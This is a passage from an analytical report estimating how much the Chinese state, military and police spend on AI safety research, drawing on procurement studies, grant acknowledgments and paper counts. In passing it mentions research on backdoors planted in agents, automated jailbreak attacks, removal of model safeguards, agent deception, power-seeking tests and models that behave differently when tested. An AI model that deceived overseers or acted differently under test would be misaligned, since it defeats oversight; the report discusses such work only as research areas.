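### Why the military needs reliable AI

In a war, an opponent would try to fool the PLA's AI. A recognition system that works well on clear pictures of ships may fail against camouflage or decoys. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) describes papers by military and defense-industry researchers whose systems recognized targets with more than 80 percent accuracy. Many of those systems had learned from overhead images of stationary targets, so they could do much worse in battle. The PLA also has little combat experience, which makes it harder to collect realistic training data such as radar signatures.

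PLA planners expect each side to attack the other's communications. Fedasiuk and colleagues suggest that the PLA may respond by putting AI on board autonomous vehicles so that they can operate without a network. Nobody may be able to stop such a vehicle if it does something unexpected.

Commanders also need to know when to distrust a recommendation. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) note that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. But inexperienced officers are probably also worse at noticing when the software is wrong. Software that explained its recommendations could help, though Chinese defense contractors acknowledge that deep learning systems are hard to interpret. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick also questions whether the PLA has enough people with the technical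 skills to build world-class systems.

These needs only partly overlap with AI safety. Research that helps a missile reliably tell a warship from a ferry makes the missile less likely to hit the ferry. That research counts under the middle rule, which covers robustness in any application. But it also makes the missile a better weapon, and it does little to help determine whether a very capable system shares its operators' goals.

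### What the PLA bought in 2020

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published between April and November 2020. These included 18,354 public contracts for equipment, from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched the contract names for 14 terms such as "intelligent," "algorithm" and "unmanned," then removed false matches by hand. This left 343 AI-related contracts, or 1.9 percent of the equipment contracts, which they sorted by use.

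| Use | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | Collision avoidance |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | Processing text in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | Automated testing of computer code |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | Early warning of cyber threats |
| Simulation and training | 22 | Simulated control of aircraft by people and machines |
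| Command and control | 15 | A decision model for battalion and company commanders |
| Target recognition | 14 | Detecting targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | Testing a domestic computing platform |

None of the categories is for robustness, testing or security, but the PLA may still have bought them. One of the earlier lists the researchers consulted, from the US Department of Defense, had a category for testing and verifying AI, which they didn't keep. A testing contract would therefore have gone under the product it tested or under "Other." The code-testing platform, for instance, went under maintenance. None of the 14 search terms meant "robust" or "trustworthy" either.

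The sorting was also partly subjective. The researchers had an AI assistant label the same contracts, and its labels matched theirs half the time at first and 62 percent of the time after the researchers revised some labels.

Translations can also be misleading. One contract was for the "autonomous and controllable transformation" of a software management system. The Chinese phrase was probably *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which usually refers to replacing foreign technology with domestic products, though the English sounds like research on keeping autonomous systems under control.

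Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This figure is 1.9 percent of the roughly $86 billion it spent on equipment, and it assumes that AI contracts cost about as much as other contracts. The AI contracts with known prices totaled only $49 million, but 40 percent of the notices listed no price and the largest projects were probably secret. An earlier CSET estimate put spending on defense-related AI research at no more than about $2.7 billion in 2018. Neither estimate separates safety work from other AI work.

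### Who won the contracts in 2023 and 2024?

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) uses a larger sample of 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou used keywords and a language model to decide which notices concerned AI, and a person settled the cases where the two disagreed. The 2,090 notices with prices were worth $535.5 million in total and averaged about $256,000.

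1,560 organizations won at least one contract, and the researchers examined the 338 that won two or more. Companies that did not report state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions. Those contracts were worth $100.8 million in total, while state-owned companies won fewer but larger contracts worth $242.9 million. Among research institutions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and the Seven Sons won 114.

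Some of the contract winners also work on AI safety. The academy's Institute of Automation, which leads Beijing's key laboratory for superalignment, won five contracts, including one for algorithms that process audio. Tsinghua University won seven. Both belong to CnAISDA, the national AI safety association. Both are large institutions, so their safety researchers may have had no part in the military work. But the connection can still affect those researchers. The University of California, Berkeley, ended a partnership with Tsinghua after a US congressional report criticized Tsinghua's defense ties.

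McFaul and colleagues classified the suppliers, not the purposes of the contracts, so their study gives no share for safety either. A few of the contracts they describe do sound relevant:

- Beijing Jiaotong University was to build a module that analyzes uncertainty in systems trained by trial and error, along with an environment for verifying them.
- Tsinghua was to write software that generates adversarial virtual targets for drones, which could help test how well a drone's targeting works.
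- Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 to design and verify an unnamed algorithm.
- Shanghai Jiao Tong University was to study "bidirectional control" of a neural network that makes decisions.

The first is the best example of robustness research. Verification may have been a small part of the Northwestern project. "Bidirectional control" could mean either that people and the network can override each other or something purely technical. The average contract for a research institution was worth $161,438, or more than 1.1 million yuan. That is over twice a typical NSFC general grant, and slightly more than NSFC may have spent on alignment and evaluation in its whole first generative AI program.

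A better count should be possible, because McFaul and colleagues included testing technology in their definition of AI and searched for terms such as "explainability" and "adversarial training." Someone with access to the original notices could sort them by purpose, though many have titles as vague as "a certain model algorithm."

### What the PLA asked for

Probasco and colleagues looked at an earlier stage of procurement. They collected more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA invited bids for AI-related products or projects. They read a large subset, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications and cyber operations. They did not count requests by technique or task, because some were vague and others covered several tasks.

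Many of the examples concern security. PLA units wanted tools to find backdoors in computer systems, detect intruders and respond to newly discovered weaknesses. One request was for deepfake detection software with four detection models and three test datasets. Most of this belongs in the broad count, and some of it is ordinary cybersecurity that may not use AI. Facial recognition systems for military bases had to resist attempts to fool them, which is closer to robustness.

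Other requests were for producing false material rather than detecting it. One unit wanted a library of fake images, video and audio, and another wanted portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. A budget line for "deepfake technology" could therefore pay for detection, production or both.

Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had to finish within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was experimenting with prototypes. A supplier could adapt an existing detector in that time but would struggle to find out why a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If the PLA funds longer research like this, it is more likely to do so through its laboratories and pre-research programs.

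### Military writers on human control

Chinese military writers disagree about how much control to give machines. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, three PLA researchers responded in 2021 to reports that a Turkish drone had attacked a person in Libya without human direction. They warned that fully autonomous weapons lack moral responsibility and seriously challenge humanitarian law. Officers often raise similar concerns in journals. An earlier CSET study found that officers and defense engineers also worried that AI could make command systems more vulnerable or leave the PLA less time to respond to an attack.

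Others think war will become too fast for people to keep up. Liu Peng, a professor at a PLA university, wrote in 2020 that most intelligent combat decision systems still kept humans in the loop. He wanted the PLA to introduce learning into combat decisions for "mutual error correction, complementarity and efficiency." In this more practical idea of trustworthy AI, people and machines presumably catch each other's mistakes.

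China has publicly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but defines them so narrowly that it could still develop many kinds. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that PLA-backed laboratories were working on target recognition and fire control, both essential parts of such weapons. The officers' concerns may be sincere, but they are weak evidence that the PLA pays for research on human control.

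Political loyalty is another part of trust. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that Chinese military commentators warned in 2023 that Western AI systems, trained on data with Western political values, could subtly influence their users. A PLA project on a model's "values" could therefore be about politics, like much of the civilian work on content control.

The PLA may also have few advanced systems to test. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve* found that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, thought the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI.

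### Police and state security

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has a First Research Institute that develops police equipment and a Third Research Institute that works on network security and digital evidence. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign researchers generally consider part of the Ministry of State Security, tests computer products for weaknesses. The center and the Third Research Institute help lead the national working group on AI safety standards, but their AI budgets are unknown.

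Police forces also buy a lot of AI. Probasco and colleagues note that China has spent more on internal security than on defense in recent years, and that much of its surveillance depends on facial recognition. Some suppliers serve several parts of the state. The speech-recognition company iFlytek helped build surveillance systems for Xinjiang and Tibet, and iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary, won 20 of the PLA contracts in the 2025 study. Making a surveillance camera harder to fool counts as robustness under the middle rule, even if it makes the people under surveillance less safe.

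State security officials spoke more openly about AI risks in 2026. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, lists Chen's six main risks:

- threats to political and ideological security
- cyberattacks
- espionage and data leaks
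- foreign technology controls and monopolies
- the use of algorithms in governing society
- changes in warfare

Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, the top models' hacking skills had changed how Beijing saw the dangers of AI. Chen's six risks, as Martin describes them, do not include AI escaping human control, which the CAC's framework, released a day later, treats as a core risk.

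China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen proposed a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, as well as more research on AI's development and on chips and software. The article gives no budget. If the state builds the platform, its cost will probably belong in the broad count, unless the platform also tests models for dangerous behavior.

### What the public records leave out

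About a quarter of the procurement records from 2020 were confidential or secret, and the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive projects out of them. Public notices also overrepresent work the PLA is willing to give to newcomers. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems in their sample.

Secrecy probably hides robustness research more than most other work. A report on when a missile's recognition system fails would be very useful to an enemy, so the PLA has good reason to keep the contract for it secret. A drone simulator is less sensitive. The small number of public contracts for robustness is therefore weak evidence that the PLA neglects it.

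Even the public notices are hard to check. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers didn't cite individual documents because the documents are sensitive. University papers are a poor substitute because they seldom mention a military use. For example, a method for measuring a drone's uncertainty could appear in a paper about delivering packages.

An estimate of China's AI safety spending should treat the military's share as unknown rather than zero. Multiplying the $1.6 billion estimate by a guessed percentage would produce a figure that looks more precise than it is.

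## What do grant acknowledgments in published papers show?

A grant acknowledgment is a note in a paper, usually near the end, that lists the work's funders and grant numbers. It can help identify state-funded safety research that is not apparent from the titles in award records, but it almost never includes the amount.

### How to read a grant number

An analyst can collect safety papers by researchers at Chinese institutions, record the funders and grant numbers, and look up the numbers in NSFC's database or other programs' award lists. This is slow, but it lets the analyst sort the papers by program and topic, for example to see whether NSFC supports more work on jailbreaks than on deception.

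Grant numbers are more useful than names because researchers translate Chinese program names in different ways. The examples in this table come from alignment and jailbreak papers published in 2025 and 2026.

| Marker | Example | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 62 at the start | 62276149 | NSFC grant in information sciences, which include computing and AI |
| 92 at the start | 92470205 | NSFC major research plan |
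| U at the start | U2341228 | NSFC joint fund with a partner |
| B in fourth place | 625B2104 | NSFC grant for a student |
| YFB after the year | 2024YFB4506200 | National Key Research and Development Program |
| ZD after the year | 2024ZD027 | Sometimes a megaproject, but unreliable |

The acknowledgments list the first four as NSFC grants and the YFB number as a key program grant. The finer distinctions rely on numbering conventions, which an analyst should check against the award records. By the same conventions, the third digit of an ordinary NSFC number gives the award year, and the fourth is 7 for a general grant and 0 for a young scientist grant, so 62276149 would be a general grant from 2022.

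A search for YFB alone would miss some of the key programs. *YF* stands for *yanfa* (研发, research and development), and the last letter marks a broad field. Programs in basic research generally use YFA, and those in areas such as health and public safety use YFC.

ZD is the least reliable marker in a grant number. Recent grants from the New Generation AI megaproject carry it, but so do grants from the brain science megaproject. The letters can also abbreviate the Chinese words for "key" (*zhongdian*) and "major" (*zhongda*). *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a grant numbered 2024ZD027 alongside NSFC money. Megaproject numbers normally have seven digits after the letters, but this one has three, so the grant probably came from another program.

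### Who paid for some recent papers?

Researchers often credit several grants in one paper. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists five NSFC grants and the Beijing Nova Program, a city program for young scientists. The oldest of the five appears to be the general grant from 2022, which NSFC probably approved before ChatGPT came out late that year. If so, a grant from before the chatbot boom later supported alignment research. The newest grant's number suggests that it dates from 2026, the year the paper appeared, so it is unlikely to have paid for much of the work.

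Another of the five grants appears to be a student grant. NSFC's AI calls barred graduate students from leading projects, but some students evidently get NSFC money in other ways. The grant number that starts with U indicates a joint fund, and an analyst would have to look up the grant to identify NSFC's partner.

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) has more varied funding. The researchers, including corresponding authors Xiting Wang and Defu Lian, change a model's internal activations to influence the values it expresses. They credit three NSFC grants, one of which appears to be part of a major research plan. This may be NSFC's plan for explainable AI, which would fit work on a model's internals, but the grant number alone doesn't confirm that.

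Wang, Lian and their coauthors also credit the Fundamental Research Funds for the Central Universities, which is central government money that universities distribute to their own staff. Renmin University of China contributed its own research funds and its public computing cloud. None of this support would appear in a search of NSFC or ministry programs, and the university could have awarded it without any outside reviewer judging an alignment proposal.

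Two papers on jailbreaks show why the number of grants is a poor guide to their value. One of them, *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025), proposes a defense. It credits what appears to be a young scientist grant and the National Science Fund for Excellent Young Scholars (Overseas), which helps bring researchers to China from abroad. The number listed for the Overseas grant, KZ37117501, does not follow NSFC's usual format and may be a university's internal account number.

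The other paper, *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), presents an automated way to attack models. Its funders include a key program, NSFC and Hunan province. The average key program project in the 2018 cycle was worth about 60 times a typical young scientist grant. But the attack paper did not necessarily cost more than the defense paper, because a key program project can support dozens of researchers and many publications.

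Some money comes from outside the main national programs. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alignment method that works on a model's output one token, or piece of a word, at a time. The paper's only stated funder is the Mainland-Hong Kong Joint Funding Scheme of Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission. This counts as Chinese state funding only if the definition includes Hong Kong's government.

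Content security papers can have both public and company support, as M3-SafetyBench did. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025) tests how well models detect harmful content, using 6,000 real Chinese examples in six categories. The researchers came from Zhejiang University, Tencent and the National University of Singapore. Companies such as Tencent have a commercial use for better moderation software. Any staff time or data they contribute usually has no grant number, so counting grants tends to overstate the state's share of joint work with companies.

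Five of the six alignment and jailbreak papers described here list NSFC as a funder. This fits its role as the main funder of university science, but the sample is small and not random, so it can't establish NSFC's share of the field.

### Concordia's count of safety papers

A proper study needs a list of papers, and Concordia AI keeps one. Its database of Chinese technical safety research covers preprints and published papers since April 2023. Chinese authors must have made a substantial contribution, and the research must concern frontier models, by which Concordia mainly means large general-purpose models and AI models for science. The database therefore leaves out many safety papers on smaller models. Concordia's reports also exclude autonomous weapons and most work on protecting data and model weights.

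| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2023, from April | About 7 a month on average |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 a month on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two figures are from Concordia AI's 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China, released on 14 July. EconoTimes reported them to a wider audience in *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

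The April 2026 count is about three times the monthly average for 2024 and eight times the average for 2023. The later counts suggest that interest kept growing after 2024, although Concordia AI thought at the end of that year that it might have leveled off, because the number of papers had stayed steady that year.

Some of the apparent growth may come from the way Concordia selects papers. Many researchers who tested small models in 2022 have since switched to large ones, so a team that did the same amount of robustness research throughout could have entered the database only after it switched. The last two figures are also for single months, and researchers tend to release papers around conference deadlines. The increase is probably too large for these effects to explain all of it, but tripling the number of papers does not mean that funding tripled.

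Concordia also identifies "key" research groups, which have at least one member who has been an anchor author on at least three frontier safety papers. Anchor authors are Concordia's term for the last two or three authors on a paper, who usually guided the research. The number of key groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 that December, mostly because of new university groups, and had reached 28 by the July 2026 report.

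The number of groups grew surprisingly little after 2024, given that the monthly count of papers tripled. The established groups may be publishing much more, or many newcomers may have written only one or two papers. Concordia may also have tightened its rule for listing groups, as it did between 2023 and 2024, when the list fell from 13 groups to 11.

Universities host 20 of the 28 key safety groups, according to EconoTimes, and Shanghai AI Laboratory coauthored roughly one in ten papers. Chinese AI research in general is similar. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) describes an index report which found that universities and public institutes form the backbone of AI research in mainland China, though influence is also concentrated in leading companies and new laboratories. Because most of the safety groups are at universities, grants are probably an important source of their funding,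 so the acknowledgments in their papers are worth collecting.

A paper in Concordia's database may have no connection to the Chinese state, so its inclusion does not show that it was state-funded. The key groups in May 2024 included a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose safety research came from staff based in the United States. The number of private company laboratories among the key groups rose from two to five by the end of that year.

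### Which topics dominate?

Alignment was the most common subject in Concordia's May 2024 report, and alignment and robustness together remained dominant through the end of the year. Much of the alignment work is about training models on human preferences, and much of the robustness work is about jailbreaks.

The alignment work is broader than that description suggests. Yang Yaodong's team at Peking University studied "weak-to-strong correction," in which a weaker model helps correct a stronger one, a problem relevant to how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance worked on unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge or behavior from a trained model. By late 2024, other teams had used unlearning to defend against jailbreaks, and researchers in two studies had looked for ways to stop people from removing a model's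 safeguards through further training.

In robustness research, a team from Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools, with considerable success. Agents have since become a larger research subject. In 2024, 17 papers in the database had "agent" in the title, about 8 percent of the roughly 210 papers implied by Concordia's monthly average. *AI Safety in China #25*, Concordia's February 2026 newsletter, highlights new Chinese research on deception by agents, weaknesses in their tool use, and automated red-teaming.

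Testing for dangerous capabilities is another established research area. Tianjin University's OpenEval checks for signs of self-awareness and power-seeking. Three 2024 papers, all by international teams, examined how AI could cause harm in science, including by helping with dangerous chemistry. Concordia puts research on scientific misuse in a wider category called systemic safety, which also includes watermarking and deepfake detection. Watermarking and deepfake detection count only under the broad rule, so Concordia's total does not exactly match any of the three counting rules.

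Interpretability of frontier models has the fewest papers of the main areas, although both their number and their share grew in 2024. Concordia attributes the shortage partly to the scope of its database, which leaves out work on smaller models even though much interpretability research uses them. This exclusion makes it harder to judge NSFC's plan for explainable AI. If the plan funded five good papers on why small neural networks memorize their training data, none would appear in the database.

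The mix of topics is weak evidence of what funders want. Researchers can study jailbreaks on the budget of a general grant, using free open models and existing test questions, while research on the inner workings of a very large model needs far more computing power. Chinese professors may well also choose jailbreaks because the topic is popular. Caixin reports that mainland Chinese AI research is more concentrated on popular topics than research elsewhere, and that US research covers a wider range.

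### Too many grants, or none at all

Counting grants exaggerates the work behind a paper when its authors credit several. For the 2026 paper on fine-tuning, dividing the credit equally among grants gives NSFC five-sixths and Beijing one-sixth, while dividing it equally between the two funders gives each half. Either method avoids counting the paper twice, but neither shows how much money each funder contributed, since a single grant could have covered almost all the costs.

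Researchers also have a reason to credit more grants than they need to. A professor who must report results to three programs can cite one paper in all three reports. Senior scientists are especially likely to hold several grants at once, and many leaders of Chinese safety groups are senior. In May 2024, 7 of the 11 key groups had an anchor author on a Stanford University list of the most-cited scientists. Joint work also adds funders, and according to Caixin, about 60 percent of AI papers in the index involved more than one institution.

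Other papers don't name their funders. Many conferences review submissions without authors' names, and a grant number could reveal who wrote a paper. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025), a preprint, still contains the NeurIPS template's instructions where the funding note would normally go. Under those instructions, authors must leave the section out of the anonymized submission and declare their funding in the final paper. An analyst should therefore use final conference versions wherever possible.

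A paper may also lack a grant acknowledgment because its laboratory paid for the work from core funding rather than a separate grant. This could be true of many papers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, though its university coauthors may name their own grants.

*C-VARC*, the collection of Chinese value rules from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing's AI safety institute, is an example of work that clearly cost money but has no acknowledgments section before its references. Forty trained annotators, paid 1.5 times the local minimum hourly wage, helped check the collection, and manual review covered 36,000 rules. Five more people took part in a separate evaluation. Core funding could have covered all of this, or the researchers could have had a grant they planned to name later. An analyst should record the funding as unknown rather than as "no state funding", which would probably be wrong.

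Military work is the hardest to find because papers seldom mention a military use. A U number is sometimes a clue, but most joint funds are unrelated to defense. Some civilian work is missing too, because a project that produces a testing platform or a draft standard may not lead to a paper.

Even a complete set of acknowledgments would not show what the state meant to support. If the proposal for the general grant from 2022 was about image recognition, for example, NSFC paid for alignment research without deciding to. That money should still count as state support, but it is not evidence of a policy on alignment. An analyst can often tell whether a grant was meant for alignment research by comparing the paper with the grant's title and abstract in NSFC's database.

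Concordia's list would make a useful study feasible, because it already sorts papers by research direction and an analyst would mainly need to add the funders. The China AI Bulletin could help fill gaps, since Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* promises fortnightly coverage of Chinese papers on alignment, robustness and evaluations. One person could read the acknowledgments of the roughly 210 papers from 2024 in a few weeks. The April 2026 rate would produce almost 700 papers a year, but a random sample of 200 would still be enough to estimate the share that name a state funder to within about seven percentage points.

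The analyst should count papers with no funding note separately, because excluding them or treating them as privately funded could change the result a lot. Converting the share of papers into an amount of money would also require asking the researchers how much of each grant they spent on safety.

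## How much does China spend on AI safety research in total?

No known study gives a figure. A rough calculation puts civilian state spending on alignment and frontier AI safety at about 50 million to 500 million yuan a year ($7 million to $74 million). Under the broad counting rule, which adds robustness and nearly everything labeled AI *anquan*, the total is about 250 million to several billion yuan. Both ranges depend on guesses about staff numbers and budget shares. They are precise enough to rule out extreme claims, but not to track changes from year to year.

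### Estimates of all public AI research

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) gives the fullest estimate, which covers 2018. It starts with government spending on science and technology that year, which was 832.7 billion yuan according to finance ministry accounts. It counts only the 436.7 billion that the ministry labeled as basic research, applied research or development, then uses two programs with public project descriptions to estimate how much of this concerned AI.

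Acharya and Arnold used National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) grants to estimate AI's share of basic research funding. A keyword search found 1,268 grants related to AI, worth 3.1 percent of the money. In NSFC's own statistics on general grants, AI's share was 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. For applied research and development, they looked at 594 tasks in calls for the National Key Research and Development Program. Only 22 tasks explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or AI methods, but 85 qualified under a looser test that included words such as "smart" and "robotics." They estimated AI's share at 1 to 3 percent for basic research and 3 to 10 percent for applied research and development.

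That gave 11.7 billion to 39 billion yuan ($1.7 billion to $5.7 billion) of civilian spending on AI research, and they added a much more speculative figure for defense. They had low to moderate confidence that the total was a few billion dollars, and more confidence that it was not tens of billions. The main weakness is that about 95 percent of the civilian figure comes from applied research and development, so the figure depends on whether 40 funding calls worth 13.6 billion yuan are representative of a pool of 371.8 billion yuan.

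Colvin and colleagues counted projects instead of extrapolating. They examined four funding mechanisms and treated three as research spending at least partly comparable to American figures. They found that these three provided $138 million for AI in 2018: $32 million from NSFC, $24 million from the key programs and $82 million from the megaproject. This is a lower bound because it omits core funding, local programs and AI work inside projects on subjects such as robotics. They declined to estimate a national total.

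The two studies differ less when compared on the same three funding mechanisms, where CSET's method gives $211 million to $452 million, or 1.5 to 3.3 times Colvin and colleagues' estimate. Most of the remaining gap between their totals arises because Acharya and Arnold applied their percentages to all civilian research, while Colvin and colleagues counted only the projects they could identify.

Both 2018 estimates are out of date, and no known study has repeated them since ChatGPT's release. The newest figure of any kind is a Bank of America forecast for 2025, reported by Fintech News Hong Kong. The bank expected 600 billion to 700 billion yuan of capital spending on AI in China, with as much as 400 billion from the government. Capital spending goes mostly to items such as data centers and equipment, so the forecast does not update the 2018 estimates. Recorded Future, a security firm, judged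 in 2025 that China's government-led AI funding likely exceeded that of US federal and state governments, but its key findings don't include an amount.

### Common errors in reading Chinese budgets

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for data centers. Trivium China (2026), which analyzes Chinese policy, pointed out that officials had projected the same sum in January 2025. Adding up announcements would therefore count it twice. The plan comes to about $60 billion a year, so treating the total as an annual budget would overstate yearly spending fivefold. The total is also a projection of all investment, some of which presumably comes from companies, and it is for infrastructure rather than research.

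Research grant totals also cover several years, though on a smaller scale. NSFC's 2026 call for explainable AI offers 22 million to 30 million yuan, but NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) shows that the grants run for three years, so the annual amount is about 7 million to 10 million yuan.

Counting guidance funds as research causes larger errors. The state's main chip investment fund began with 138.7 billion yuan and received another 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Colvin and colleagues estimate that guidance funds invested at most $6 billion in AI in 2018. That upper limit is more than 40 times the research spending they could identify, so an estimate that includes these funds mostly measures venture capital.

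China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* gives the 2025 science and technology budget as 1.24 trillion yuan. Wang (2026), in *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*, gives 426.42 billion yuan for 2026. The second figure is lower evidently because it covers only the central government, while the first covers every level of government. The central government's share for 2025 works out at about 388 billion yuan. Adding the central and national figures would count the central money twice.

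A single project can also be counted twice. Colvin and colleagues found that local governments sometimes appeared to be among the main sponsors of key programs, but the award notices did not name the sponsors. If a province and a ministry each announced the full value of a joint program, an outsider could easily record it as two programs.

The "science and technology" budget heading also covers more than research. In 2018, only 52 percent of the money under it was in the three categories that Acharya and Arnold counted as research and development. The rest included administration, popular science and a large sum with no published purpose.

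Dollar estimates also depend on the exchange rate. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 6.4 yuan to the dollar for the chip fund's first round and 7.2 for the 2024 round, and recent reports use about 6.8. Differences in local prices matter more. Suppose a doctoral student costs 100,000 yuan a year in Beijing and $60,000 in Boston. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the Beijing student costs less than $15,000, so a Chinese program would look about a quarter the size of an American one with the same number of students.

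Economists correct for this with purchasing-power rates, which compare what money buys in each country. These rates work reasonably well for salaries but would mislead for computing, because Chinese laboratories don't get advanced chips at a discount. Research on large models needs both people and chips, so neither the purchasing-power rate nor the market rate is quite right. The dollar figures for the estimates below use the market rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

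### An estimate from below

One way to estimate the total is to start with documented grants and then add the cost of people who work on safety without a grant. The table spreads each planned sum over the life of the grants and assumes an even split between topics where the funder gave no breakdown.

| Source | Safety-related money (yuan) | Per year, narrow | Per year, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI megaproject, four tasks from 2020–2022 | About 105 million over three to five years | 0 | 21–35 million |
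| NSFC data science and AI call, 2024 | About 8.8 million over two years | 1.5 million | 4.4 million |
| NSFC explainable AI plan, 2026, two topics | 6–10 million over three years | 0 | 2–3.3 million |
| NSFC intelligent software plan, 2026, one topic | 2.8 million over four years | 0 | 0.7 million |
| Shanghai large-model call, 2025 | Up to 2 million for one year | 0 | Up to 2 million |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 30–45 million |

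Some relevant work appears under other headings. The software plan, for example, includes formal verification of systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, a topic that counts under the middle and broad rules. The totals are only a guide to scale because the grants don't all cover the same years. The 2026 NSFC grants start in January 2027, when many of the megaproject teams should have finished.

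The narrow total would pay for about seven doctoral students at 200,000 yuan each, including computing. That can't be all the field's funding, because Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese frontier safety papers in April 2026 alone, as EconoTimes reported. Most of the money must come from ordinary grants, core funding and companies.

The next table therefore estimates the cost of people. The cost per person includes pay or stipends, computing and overheads, and covers only time spent on the relevant research.

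| Component | Low assumption | High assumption | Result (yuan a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading university groups | 20 groups of 5 people at 200,000 yuan each | 20 groups of 15 people at 400,000 yuan each | 20–120 million |
| State-funded laboratories | 50 people at 600,000 yuan | 300 people at 1.2 million yuan | 30–360 million |
| Narrow total | | | 50–480 million |
| Other NSFC grants | 0.25 percent of awards | 1 percent of awards | 93–371 million |
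| Ministry programs | 21 million yuan | 100 million yuan | 21–100 million |
| Testing, standards and police institutes | 200 people at 400,000 yuan | 1,000 people at 600,000 yuan | 80–600 million |
| Broad total | | | 244 million–1.55 billion |

Most of these inputs are estimates. Concordia AI identified 20 key university groups, but the number of people in them is a guess, as are all the other staff numbers and costs. The laboratory row is meant to cover Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the dedicated bodies in Beijing. The low figure for ministry programs is based on the megaproject's earlier rate of spending. The high figure allows for larger sums in recent rounds that have no published budget.

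The row for other NSFC grants uses figures from Li (2026). *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding* reports that the foundation awarded 37.07 billion yuan to 58,800 projects in 2025. The average project received about 630,000 yuan, so the row allows for roughly 150 to 590 projects a year outside the 20 groups. Those shares equal a quarter to a third of the AI share that Acharya and Arnold found for 2018. AI probably takes more of NSFC's budget now, in which case the safety projects would be a smaller fraction of its AI funding.

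The estimate is based on money because the number of grants has become a poor guide to spending. Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* reports that NSFC's awards to early-career researchers rose by half in 2026. Total projects rose by about 19 percent, while the budget for the Natural Science Fund grew by only 6 percent. A search of award titles could therefore show a boom in alignment grants even if most of them were small.

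Adding the documented narrow grants to the second table would probably count some university researchers' pay twice. The estimate leaves out the military, whose spending is unknown, and small university groups with one or two papers.

Dividing the estimated totals by the number of papers gives a rough check. If half of the roughly 680 papers a year implied by the April 2026 count had state funding and met the narrow rule, the low total works out to about 146,000 yuan a paper, enough to fund one student for nine months at the low rate. The high total works out to 1.4 million yuan a paper, enough to fund a university researcher for three and a half years at the high rate. The low figure is cheap for a paper with several authors and the high figure is expensive for a routine jailbreak test, so the true total is probably between the two estimates.

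### An estimate from above

The alternative is to take all public AI research spending and multiply it by a safety share. Both numbers need some work.

The government's science and technology budget grew by about 49 percent between 2018 and 2025, from 832.7 billion to 1.24 trillion yuan. Scaling up Acharya and Arnold's civilian range by the same percentage gives 17 billion to 58 billion yuan ($2.5 billion to $8.5 billion). This assumes that AI's share of research has not changed since 2018. That share has almost certainly grown, and if it has doubled, every result below doubles too.

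NSFC funding is also becoming a weaker proxy for basic research spending. Yicai Global's *China’s Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* lists three lines in the 2026 basic research budget: 41.9 billion yuan for the Natural Science Fund, 22.8 billion for special basic research projects and 20.5 billion for other basic research. The last two grew by 44 and 50 percent, respectively. By these figures, NSFC's share of the three-line total fell from about 57 percent to 49 percent in a year.

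No published estimate of the safety share is known, but the calls with published topics and budgets give a starting point. The megaproject's four rounds, NSFC's two AI calls, the 2025 round of its explainable AI plan and the Shanghai call offered about 2.54 billion yuan in total. Roughly 3.4 million yuan (0.13 percent) of that was for alignment, and about 119 million yuan (4.7 percent) was for safety work under the broad rule.

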